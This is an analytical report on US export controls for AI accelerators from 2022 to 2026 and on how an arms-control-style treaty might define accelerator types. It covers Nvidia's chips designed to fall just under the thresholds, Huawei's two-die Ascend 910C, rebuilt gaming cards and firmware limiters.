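In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its A100 accelerator or the forthcoming H100 to China. Nvidia told investors that the order also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak speed and the speed of its links to other chips.

In October BIS replaced this comparison with numbers. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for a chip that met both of these conditions:

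- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, adding up all its connections in both directions but leaving out memory.
- Its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to at least 4,800.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Accelerators typically run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same score at either length. BIS gave two examples of chips exactly at the threshold, one performing 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and the other 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

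The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, 4 percent above the threshold. Its dedicated links to other accelerators carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The published thresholds therefore set almost the same baseline as the order to Nvidia.

BIS used the highest speed that the maker claimed in a manual or brochure and did not require anyone to test the chip. It excluded gains from sparsity, a method of skipping zeros that lets makers advertise twice the speed.

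BIS defined bit length as the greatest length of any input or output. This definition was flawed because AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits. A chip that performed 200 trillion such operations per second would score 3,200 if the bit length was 16 and 6,400 if it was 32. Read literally, the definition gave the higher figure, although BIS's examples mentioned only one length for each operation.

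### The A800 and the H800

In November 2022, about a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800. It had the same arithmetic speed as the A100, but its dedicated links carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Its connection to the server added 64, for a total of 464. In 2023 Nvidia modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, which kept the H100's speed in the number formats used for AI but had links that carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Its faster server connection added 128, for a total of 528.

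Nvidia told reporters that the A800 met the government's test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The second assurance was necessary because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the forbidden link speed.

Slower links matter when thousands of chips train one model, because the chips must keep exchanging results. Suppose that each training step on H100s takes 80 milliseconds of arithmetic and 20 of communication. The H800's links run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, so communication takes 45 milliseconds and the step takes 125 instead of 100. The H800 then trains at 80 percent of the H100's speed, even though its arithmetic score is more than three times the threshold.

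Programmers can recover part of that loss by making the chips calculate and communicate at the same time. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its December 2024 technical report. The link limit therefore slowed Chinese developers but did not stop them from training advanced models.

BIS joined the two conditions with "and", so designers could avoid the controls by making a chip that met only one of them. Nvidia chose to miss the condition that would disadvantage its customers less.

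### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS published a new test in October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that BIS had removed link speed, the criterion Nvidia had designed its China chips around. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS explained that some chips below the 2022 thresholds were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

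Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses two measures:

- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
- Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations on data sheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, TPP is the speed on the data sheet times the bit length. BIS fixed the earlier flaw by counting only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its highest score applies.

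The H100's data sheet lists about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers without sparsity, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The die measures 814 square millimetres, so the performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

BIS combined the two measures into two control categories, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. The table shows where a data-centre chip belongs.

| TPP | Density for 3A090.a | Density for 3A090.b | Density for neither |
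|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | None | None | Any |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 5.92 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Under 3.2 |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Under 1.6 |
| 4,800 or more | Any | None | None |

Category 3A090.a was stricter than 3A090.b for data-centre chips. A company could sell a data-centre chip in 3A090.b under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which for China required the company to notify BIS in advance and wait for its answer. The H100, H800, A100 and A800 all fell into 3A090.a because their TPP was above 4,800, regardless of link speed.

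Nvidia's next China chip, the H20, performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold. Nvidia built it on the H100's 814 mm² die, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91, below the 3.2 that would have put it in 3A090.b.

Two smaller accelerators that Nvidia prepared for China at the same time stayed below other thresholds in the table. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,912 and a density of 3.14, just under the threshold of 3.2. The L2 has a density of about 5.2, well above 3.2, but its TPP of about 1,544 is below the minimum of 1,600.

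In the 2023 rule, BIS also simplified the calculation by covering only chips with at least one digital processing unit. The 2022 text had a broad list of unconventional designs and a separate formula for analog chips, which calculate with continuous signals instead of digits, but the new text has no formula for analog arithmetic.

### How extra silicon lowers the score

BIS added a performance density test because buyers could get around a limit on speed alone by replacing one restricted chip with many smaller ones. The law firm Baker McKenzie described the change as a response to that workaround. The test makes the substitution expensive. Seven H20s have slightly more total processing performance than one H100, but they use 5,698 square millimetres of silicon instead of 814.

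The performance density threshold, which divides TPP by die area, makes a chip's legal status depend on silicon that may contribute nothing to its speed. At the H100's density, a die of only about 122 square millimetres could deliver the H20's TPP of 2,368. A data-centre chip with that die would fall into 3A090.a, because its density of 19.4 is far above the threshold of 5.92. If the maker enlarged the die to more than 740 square millimetres without raising its TPP, the density would drop below 3.2 and the chip would need no licence under these thresholds. The H20's die exceeds that size by 74 square millimetres.

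BIS calculates performance density by dividing a chip's performance by its applicable die area, which includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors. These transistors have channels that rise above the surface of the silicon, and chipmakers use them in advanced processes. A maker therefore cannot lower the density by adding memory or a cheap die from an old production line. But the rule counts the whole area of an eligible die, including any inactive circuits. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed on a die of the same size, and its performance is divided by all 814 square millimetres.

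Below a TPP of 1,600, density does not matter. In principle, a maker could divide the H100's processing performance among ten chips with a TPP of 1,583 each, on dies of about 81 square millimetres. Together they would match the H100 with the same amount of silicon, and the thresholds in the table would not require a licence for any of them. The buyer would still have to connect ten chips, but after October 2023 the rule did not limit the speed of the connections.

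### The same die in a gaming card

For chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", BIS set only one threshold, a TPP of 4,800. A gaming chip below it needs no licence under 3A090, however high its density, and one above it can qualify for the notification procedure. This exemption kept many consumer products out of the rule, but the RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, was over the threshold with a TPP of about 5,285.

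At the end of December 2023, Nvidia released the RTX 4090D for China, with 456 active matrix-multiplying units instead of the RTX 4090's 512. The clock rate stayed the same, so peak speed on 16-bit numbers fell from about 330 to 294.2 trillion operations per second. The TPP is 294.2 × 16, or about 4,707, which is 1.9 percent below the threshold. The die measures about 609 square millimetres, so the density is 4,707 ÷ 609, or about 7.7.

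A data-centre chip with these scores would fall into 3A090.a because its density is above 5.92. The L20 uses the same die design as the RTX 4090D, but Nvidia sells it for data centres and so had to limit its TPP to 1,912 to avoid a licence. The gaming card could have nearly two and a half times as much.

The next table applies both versions of the rule to Nvidia's chips. The link speeds leave out the ordinary connection to the server, which is the only external link the gaming cards have.

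| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed, GB/s | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | None needed | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | None needed | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | None needed | None needed |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | None | None needed | Licence or notification |
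| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | None | None needed | None needed |

An inspector could measure everything in this table except whether Nvidia had designed or marketed a chip for data centres, which depends on the company's intentions and sales material. Buyers can still put gaming cards into servers. The CFE Treaty required the owner of an exempted MT-LB to alter the vehicle, but BIS required no physical change to a gaming chip.

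### Whether Nvidia gamed the rule

The argument that Nvidia gamed the thresholds is based on how little it gave up to meet them. The A800 and H800 kept the arithmetic performance that made the original chips valuable for AI. The H20 and RTX 4090D came within two percent of the thresholds, which is very unlikely to be an accident. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold in a way that enabled AI work, she would put export controls on it the very next day.

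Nvidia argued that it had obeyed the law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published exact numbers, explained how to calculate them and told companies to use the figures in their own brochures. BIS had also consulted industry before setting the 2023 thresholds, and reported in the rule that it had worked on them extensively with its technical advisory committees, which include company representatives. A few days after her warning, Raimondo herself said that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, as long as it did not sell the most powerful ones.

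Nvidia's conduct can be described as circumventing the rule's purpose or as complying with the rule, and on legality the evidence supports compliance more strongly. Nvidia did not hide what it was doing, and a company has no duty to stay further below a limit than the law requires. The charge of circumvention is stronger as a criticism of the rule, because BIS wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced models and the thresholds measured that ability only in part. BIS in effect conceded this when it controlled the A800 and H800 in 2023.

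Nvidia also responded faster than BIS. It needed about a month to offer the A800, while BIS took more than a year to put a rule covering the chip into effect. Amending a treaty by consensus would probably take even longer.

### The H20 as a baseline

Once BIS had removed the link limit, Nvidia could give the H20 the same 900-gigabyte-per-second links as the H100. Neither version of the rule limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from and writes to its memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100.

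Memory bandwidth is especially important when a trained model generates text. To produce each token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip has to read essentially all of a standard model's parameters. If these take up 70 gigabytes, memory bandwidth limits the H100 to about 48 tokens per second (3,350 ÷ 70) and the H20 to about 57. The H20 can therefore be 19 percent faster at this task, despite having only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because a chip can then read each parameter once and use it for several users.

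On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that achieved the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD also needed a licence for its China chip, the MI308. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

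The order filled the gap in the 2023 formula by returning to the August 2022 method of using a named product as the baseline, in this case the H20. But Nvidia's published description of the order did not explain how to combine memory bandwidth and link bandwidth, so a maker whose chip had 5 percent less of each than the H20 could not have calculated whether it needed a licence.

The government reversed its position within about three months, although the H20's specifications had not changed since April. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licences for the H20, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales. A national licensing authority can reverse its position on a chip, but a treaty party would need some assurance that the chip's status would last.

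### The limits of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and faster memory. *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl, gives the H200's speed as 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is also 15,832. Under the 2023 rule, exporting a chip with that TPP to China would have required a licence, which BIS would ordinarily have refused.

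The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,918 by AMD's published figures, 0.4 percent below the limit. Nvidia had spent years designing chips to meet BIS's thresholds, but this time BIS set the threshold to fit an existing chip.

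This was the first of the published tests to limit memory bandwidth, and BIS defined it so that designers could not easily hide bandwidth from the total. The total included bandwidth to memory both inside and outside the package. If a chip reached some memory over a link to other equipment, the maker had to count that bandwidth as either memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. But BIS only required exporters to report link bandwidth and did not cap it.

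BIS also no longer relies on manufacturers' published specifications. A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial interest in the sale, must test samples from every shipment. The tests take place in the United States and confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and capacity, and link bandwidth.

The application contains something close to a type definition. The exporter identifies the product by the four values that the laboratory checks and by its power consumption at maximum TPP, and must explain any change in these specifications since the model's launch or an earlier shipment. The launch values therefore serve as a baseline, but BIS set no percentage change at which a model becomes a different product.

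A further condition makes chips designed only for China impractical under this policy. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total TPP of the same product that the maker has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to customers in the United States, it could send up to 200,000 to China. A model with no American sales, such as a new version of the A800 made only for China, would have an allowance of zero, however slow it was.

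In the rule's summary, BIS limits the policy to chips that were already commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. That condition would have excluded every later model, as a closed list of existing types does. But the amended regulations do not include it, so a chip released in March 2026 could qualify if it met the other requirements.

### Tariffs with numerical windows

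The United States also imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips in January 2026. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* gives two ranges, which use the measures from the export rules. Within the three customs categories concerned, a product is subject to the tariff if it is, or contains, a logic chip with values inside either range:

- a TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500, with memory bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 gigabytes per second
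- a TPP above 20,800 and below 21,100, with memory bandwidth above 5,800 and below 6,200 gigabytes per second

The H200 deliberately falls into the first range and the MI325X into the second. The government's fact sheet described the tariff as applying to those two chips, according to *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, and JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes the ranges as designed to capture them. Chips made abroad had to enter the United States for testing before going to China, so the import tariff was probably also a way to collect the 25 percent that Trump had announced.

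The table compares these chips with some close relatives, using approximate figures from the makers' data sheets.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Below both export limits of January 2026 | Inside a tariff range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,918 | 5,300 | Yes | No |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
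| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

The ranges identify the two products without naming them. They do this mainly through memory bandwidth, because the H100 has the same TPP as the H200, and the MI300X has the same TPP as the MI325X.

Chipmakers can also easily move a chip out of such narrow ranges. If AMD lowered the MI325X's peak speed by 0.6 percent, its TPP would drop below 20,800 and the tariff would no longer apply, while the chip would still be under both export limits. Nvidia could take the H200 out of the first range by raising its memory bandwidth about 4 percent, from 4,800 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The export rule makes it harder to avoid the tariff this way, because the maker would have to explain the change to BIS and, if the altered chip counted as a new product, sell that version in the United States first.

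### Companies abroad and rented chips

By 2026 much of the rulemaking concerned who could use the chips. In May 2025 BIS had announced that it would not enforce its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing scheme that included country quotas measured in TPP. Exporters were then unsure which older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters still needed licences to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries outside China of companies headquartered there, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports. The same applied to subsidiaries of companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.

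A Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The company could therefore use an H100 that it was not allowed to buy, and no definition of a controlled chip could have prevented this.

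Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence if they know that controlled chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12,000,000, which 758 H100s would exceed. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the chips between them.

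The November rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on. American companies are excepted from these requirements. The rule exempted remote computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. Data centres already serving the restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally repealed most of the 2025 worldwide scheme.

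Under an earlier rule, factories had to presume that certain advanced chips belonged in 3A090.a and were meant for data centres, unless BIS had approved or authorised the designer. A factory could overcome the presumption in several ways, such as by showing that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule narrows these options, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The presumption also limits the gaming exemption for the chips it covers, because a designer without approval can no longer rely on its own description of the chip's market.

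## Cut-down, multi-die and rebuilt accelerators

The US thresholds apply to whatever product an exporter wants to ship, so BIS never had to group products into types. Treaty drafters would have to, and they could define a type by the die, the package, the board or the product name. The choice affects which accelerators count as the same type, because Nvidia sells the same die under many names, both Nvidia and Huawei sell pairs of dies as single chips, and workshops rebuild some cards after sale.

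### One die behind seven products

Nvidia's Hopper generation of data-centre accelerators, which began with the H100, all use a die called the GH100. According to Nvidia (2022), the die measures 814 square millimetres, has 144 identical arithmetic blocks and can connect to six stacks of memory. The table combines figures from Nvidia, Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, Lockwood's public notes on data-centre hardware and the cloud company Spheron. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

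| Product | Active blocks, of 144 | Speed | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Link speed, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM5 (module) | 132 (92%) | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H100 PCIe (plug-in card) | 114 (79%) | 756 | 80 | 2,000 | 600 |
| H100 NVL (pair of cards, figures for one) | 132 (92%) | 835 | 94 | 3,900 | 600 |
| H200 (module) | 132 (92%) | 989 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 |
| GH200 (module with an ordinary processor) | 132 (92%) | 989 | 96 or 144 | Up to 4,800 | 900 |
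| H800 (module for China) | 132 (92%) | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 (module for China) | 78 (54%) | 148 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |

None of these products uses all 144 blocks, partly because of binning. Spheron explains that a die that cannot run 132 blocks reliably can still become an H100 PCIe, which needs only 114.

A product's speed depends on more than its number of active blocks. The H100 NVL has as many as the H100 SXM5 but is 16 percent slower, because each card may draw only 400 watts instead of 700. The H20 has 78 active blocks, 59 percent of the SXM5's number, but only 15 percent of its speed. At the SXM5's speed per block, the H20 would perform about 585 trillion operations per second, four times what it achieves. Nvidia must therefore have slowed the remaining blocks as well as switching some off.

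Treaty inspectors would also need to take their baseline from a finished product. When Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, it listed a preliminary memory bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes per second for the module. The version it sold reached 3,350, or 12 percent more. Under a treaty with a 10 percent margin for memory bandwidth, inspectors who used the announced figure as their baseline would have classified the finished H100 as a new type.

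If a treaty defined types by die, all seven products and anything else Nvidia made from the GH100 would belong to one type. The CFE Treaty used a similar default for armoured carriers. The drawback is that an H20 would count as much as an H100, which is nearly seven times as fast.

A definition by package would separate the H200 from the H100, because the H200 has six memory stacks and the H100 has five, but it would not separate the H800 from the H100, because their packages look the same. A definition by board would separate cards from modules, but it would not separate the H100, H200, H800 and H20 modules from each other, because they all have the same form. A definition by name would give at least seven types. It could also distort the count, because Nvidia launched the H100 NVL as a single product containing two cards.

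If one party suspects that a supposedly new accelerator contains a GH100, inspectors could measure the die, or X-ray a closed package, and compare it with a GH100 sample. They could also read the device identifier, a code that an accelerator reports when a server starts up, although altered firmware could report a false one. Public lists give the code as 2330 for the H100 module and 2335 for the H200.

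The H100 has a stronger form of identification, a secret key that Nvidia burns into each chip at the factory. An inspector can send the chip a random number and check the signature it returns. This confirms which chip in Nvidia's records the inspector is testing, so a false label would not mislead the inspector. The inspector would still need Nvidia's fuse records to know which parts of that chip are permanently off.

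### When the maker revises the die

A treaty that defined types by die would also need a rule for die revisions. In August 2024 Nvidia told investors that it had changed a mask for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, to raise the share of working dies. A mask is the stencil that a factory uses to print one layer of a circuit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Blackwell had needed no functional changes. Customers could not have detected the revision with speed tests, and the public knew about it only because Nvidia disclosed it.

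Revision codes are of limited help because the maker supplies them, so matching codes do not prove that two dies have the same circuits. The die in the RTX 4090 gaming card, for example, is marked AD102-300-A1, where AD102 is the die design, 300 the sales version and A1 the revision.

An independent laboratory could check whether a die has been revised by stripping it layer by layer and photographing the wiring, which destroys the die. An X-ray of the package would not show such small changes. The foundry, the factory that prints the dies, has better evidence, because it needs a new mask for every layer that changes and records which masks it used for each batch of wafers. Treaty drafters could require makers to report every revision but count it as a new type only if its speed, memory or links had changed enough. Otherwise a maker could use a trivial wiring repair to claim a new type.

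### Two Blackwell dies in one package

The machines that print advanced circuits can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time, so Nvidia could not make a conventional die much larger than the GH100, which has 80 billion transistors. For Blackwell, it put two large dies in each package and connected them with a link fast enough for software to treat them as one processor. TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300* reports that an improved version of the package has 208 billion transistors and up to 288 gigabytes of memory.

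Counting dies instead of packages can greatly change how fast a stock of accelerators seems to grow. According to Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025), Huang said that the four largest American cloud companies bought 1.3 million Hopper accelerators in 2024 and had bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages by March 2025. Purchases therefore rose 38 percent by package but 177 percent by die, from 1.3 million to 3.6 million, because a Hopper accelerator has one die and a Blackwell package has two.

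A maker can also sell a version of such a package with half the dies. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was preparing a chip for China, the B30A, with one Blackwell die instead of two. A treaty that defined types by die would put the B30A in the same type as the full chip but count it as one die instead of two, which fits because it would be roughly half as fast. Under a package definition, it would be a new type.

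### What Nvidia counted as a GPU

Nvidia's accelerators are usually called GPUs (graphics processing units), but Nvidia changed what it counts as one GPU in 2025 and changed it back in 2026. It had named its Blackwell rack, a cabinet of linked servers, NVL72 after its 72 packages. In his speech at Nvidia's March 2025 conference, transcribed in *NVIDIA at GTC 2025*, Huang said that calling a two-die Blackwell chip one GPU "was wrong". Every die would count as a GPU starting with the next generation, Rubin. Huang preferred to count dies partly because how they are assembled "could change from time to time".

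Nvidia therefore called its first Rubin rack NVL144, although it had 72 packages, like the Blackwell rack, as the research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out. Huang did not rename the Blackwell rack, so a Rubin package counted as two GPUs and a Blackwell package as one. At the start of 2026, Nvidia returned to counting packages and renamed the Rubin rack NVL72, as CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports.

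Nvidia then reused the old names for different machines, as described in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026). NVL144 now refers to a later rack with 144 packages of Rubin Ultra, an improved version of Rubin. In July, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) noted rumours that this rack would slip from 2027 to 2028.

| Name | Meaning in March 2025 | Meaning in March 2026 |
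|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | Blackwell rack: 72 packages, 144 dies | Also a Rubin rack: 72 packages, 144 dies |
| NVL144 | Rubin rack: 72 packages, 144 dies | Rubin Ultra rack: 144 packages |
| NVL576 | Rubin Ultra rack: 144 packages, 576 dies | Eight linked Rubin Ultra racks: 576 packages |

If a treaty signed in 2025 had allowed a country 1,000 "NVL576 systems", the country could have argued a year later that this allowed four times as many packages.

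Rubin is the newest Nvidia generation on sale. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), each package has 336 billion transistors and performs 50,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, five times as many as Blackwell.

Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said on 1 December that the company was shipping more than 1,000 of these racks a month. Park Ji-eun (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, converted this to 72,000 GPUs. Counting each die as a GPU would give 144,000. If a treaty allowed a country a million GPUs and it received 1,000 racks a month, it would reach the limit in about seven months if dies were counted and fourteen if packages were. Nvidia's product page describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which would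 have been 80,000 under the 2025 usage.

The change of names has already confused people in the trade. Nvidia's HGX B300 is a server board with eight Blackwell Ultra packages. The hardware site ServeTheHome covered it as the NVL16, while TechInsights' *NVIDIA HGX B300 Benchmarking for AI Infrastructure* calls it NVL8. *HGX B300 NVL16 Architecture Guide for Enterprise AI*, from the hardware seller eSaiTech, treats these as different platforms and says the NVL16 has twice as many GPUs. This seems to be a mistake, because ServeTheHome gives the NVL16 up to 2.3 terabytes of memory, which is what eight packages of 288 gigabytes provide. An inspector could settle the question by removing the heatsinks and counting the packages.

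### Huawei's two-die Ascend 910C

Huawei's Ascend 910C raises the same question, but its dies are less closely connected. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* (2025) describes it as essentially two of Huawei's earlier 910B chips in one package, with twice the memory. TrendForce cites an estimate of 800 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, about 80 percent of the H100's speed, and a memory bandwidth of 3,200 gigabytes per second. At that estimated speed, the package would have a TPP of 12,800, or 6,400 per die. TrendForce also reports that each die sits on its own slab of silicon wiring and a cheaper organic base connects the two slabs.

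*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper from Huawei, describes a machine with 384 of these chips, or 768 dies. To run the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, Huawei's engineers typically use 160 chips as 320 separate processors. Each die holds one "expert", a section of the model that handles only some of the text. If a treaty counted whatever software treats as one processor, it would count a Blackwell package once and a 910C twice, but programmers could change that count without changing the hardware.

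The name is even less reliable, because Huawei's paper calls the chip "Ascend 910", which was also the name of an accelerator with one computing die that Huawei launched in 2019. Photographs described in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* show that the original 910 and the 910B have different dies. The original has 32 cores for AI arithmetic, while the chip in Huawei's paper has two dies with 24 each. A treaty that listed "Ascend 910" could therefore mean a chip with 32 cores or one with 48.

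A treaty that used the die as its unit would have to specify which dies count. The original 910 package contained a computing die, a die for moving data in and out, four memory stacks and two blank dies that only made the package more uniform. An inspector who counted each memory stack once could find eight pieces of silicon, only one of which was a computing die.

Outsiders have already gathered the kind of evidence that a dispute over the 910C would require. The chip teardown firm TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its initial analyses of the 910C. It had examined the 910B the year before. Notebookcheck reports that a teardown of the 910C found dies made by TSMC, and that TSMC identified them as the same die that analysts had examined in October 2024. TSMC had a reason to say this, because newer dies would have suggested that it was still supplying Huawei.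 A treaty body could check the claim by comparing the die with TSMC's masks and production records.

But one teardown does not show what is in every 910C. TrendForce cites reports that both TSMC and the Chinese foundry SMIC make dies for the chip. Each foundry has its own rules for laying out circuits, so a TSMC die and an SMIC die would probably look different under a microscope even if they had the same cores and speed. A treaty could classify them as one type by performance, but inspectors would need a reference sample from each foundry.

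### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

A maker's declaration about a card can become inaccurate after the sale if someone rebuilds the card. By late 2023, workshops in China were moving the main chips of RTX 4090 gaming cards onto slimmer boards that fit into servers. Later versions had 48 gigabytes of memory instead of the original 24.

Rebuilding doesn't change the card's arithmetic speed or die area, so its TPP and performance density stay the same, but the card can then run larger models. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs about 35 gigabytes, so it fits on the rebuilt card but not on the original. The rebuilt card resembles Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre card that has the same die design and 48 gigabytes of memory and is about 10 percent faster.

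A type defined by die would include the rebuilt card, the original gaming card and the L40S. A definition based on the package would not distinguish the rebuilt card from the original either, because a gaming card's memory chips sit on the board around the package, whereas the H100's memory is inside it. Nor would the product name, because sellers still call the rebuilt card an RTX 4090. Only a definition that included the board and its memory would separate the two versions.

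The evidence is fairly easy to collect. The rebuilt card still has the main chip of an RTX 4090, and normally its device identifier, but a test program can fill 48 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia never sold an RTX 4090 with that much, so the mismatch shows someone altered the card. Photographs of the original board would confirm it. The foundry's records would not help, because the chip left the factory as an ordinary gaming part.

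The owner would have to report the change, since neither Nvidia nor the foundry took part in it. The CFE Treaty dealt with alterations by owners when it exempted the MT-LB, but in that case the owner removed a capability and wanted inspectors to see the result. The owner of a rebuilt card would have a reason to hide the change if the extra memory made the card count for more.

### The mining limiter of 2021

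Nvidia once created something close to a variant by using a limit that relied partly on firmware. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060, a gaming card designed to run at about half speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to keep miners from buying up cards meant for gamers. That May it added the limiter to new versions of three other cards, including the RTX 3080, and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate". The new versions ran games as fast as the earlier ones.

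The limiter failed in stages. In March 2021, less than a month after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia confirmed that the limit no longer worked on some cards. By August, miners were getting about 70 percent of full speed from the limited cards, and in May 2022 they reached full speed on most models. Ethereum ended mining about four months later, in September, which would have made the limiter unnecessary.

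Nvidia had given the limited cards their own device identifiers and chip markings, so anyone could still tell them from the older cards after the limit had failed. By the summer of 2022, most of the limited cards could mine as fast as the originals. They would have met START I's requirement that a variant be visibly different, but not its requirement that it differ in function. An inspector checking the markings would still have confirmed them as a variant.

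The failure is strong evidence against giving an accelerator a lower count because of a limit its owner might be able to remove. Miners had the cards and a financial reason to unlock them, and a government with a stock of limited accelerators would have the hardware, a motive and more engineers. Removing such a limit can also be much quicker than converting a vehicle, because one piece of software can unlock thousands of identical chips, while each MT-LB needed its own welding and seats. A country that unlocked 100,000 accelerators limited to half speed would gain the equivalent of 50,000 unrestricted ones without acquiring any hardware.

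Nvidia's limiter had a harder task than most, however, because it had to detect one kind of calculation and leave every other at full speed. A treaty limit could cap the clock rate for all calculations. A maker can also design data-centre chips to reject firmware without a valid signature. These differences might make a limit last longer, but they do not make it permanent, so negotiators would be safer counting each accelerator at the highest speed its unfused hardware can reach. They could still use a firmware setting to identify a variant that counts the same as the original.

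### Choosing the unit

The next table shows whether each possible definition would count two related products as the same type. The board column assumes that inspectors compare the board's layout and any memory mounted on it.

| Products compared | By die | By package | By board | By name | Evidence to settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H800 modules | Same | Same | Same | Different | Measured link speed, then fuse records |
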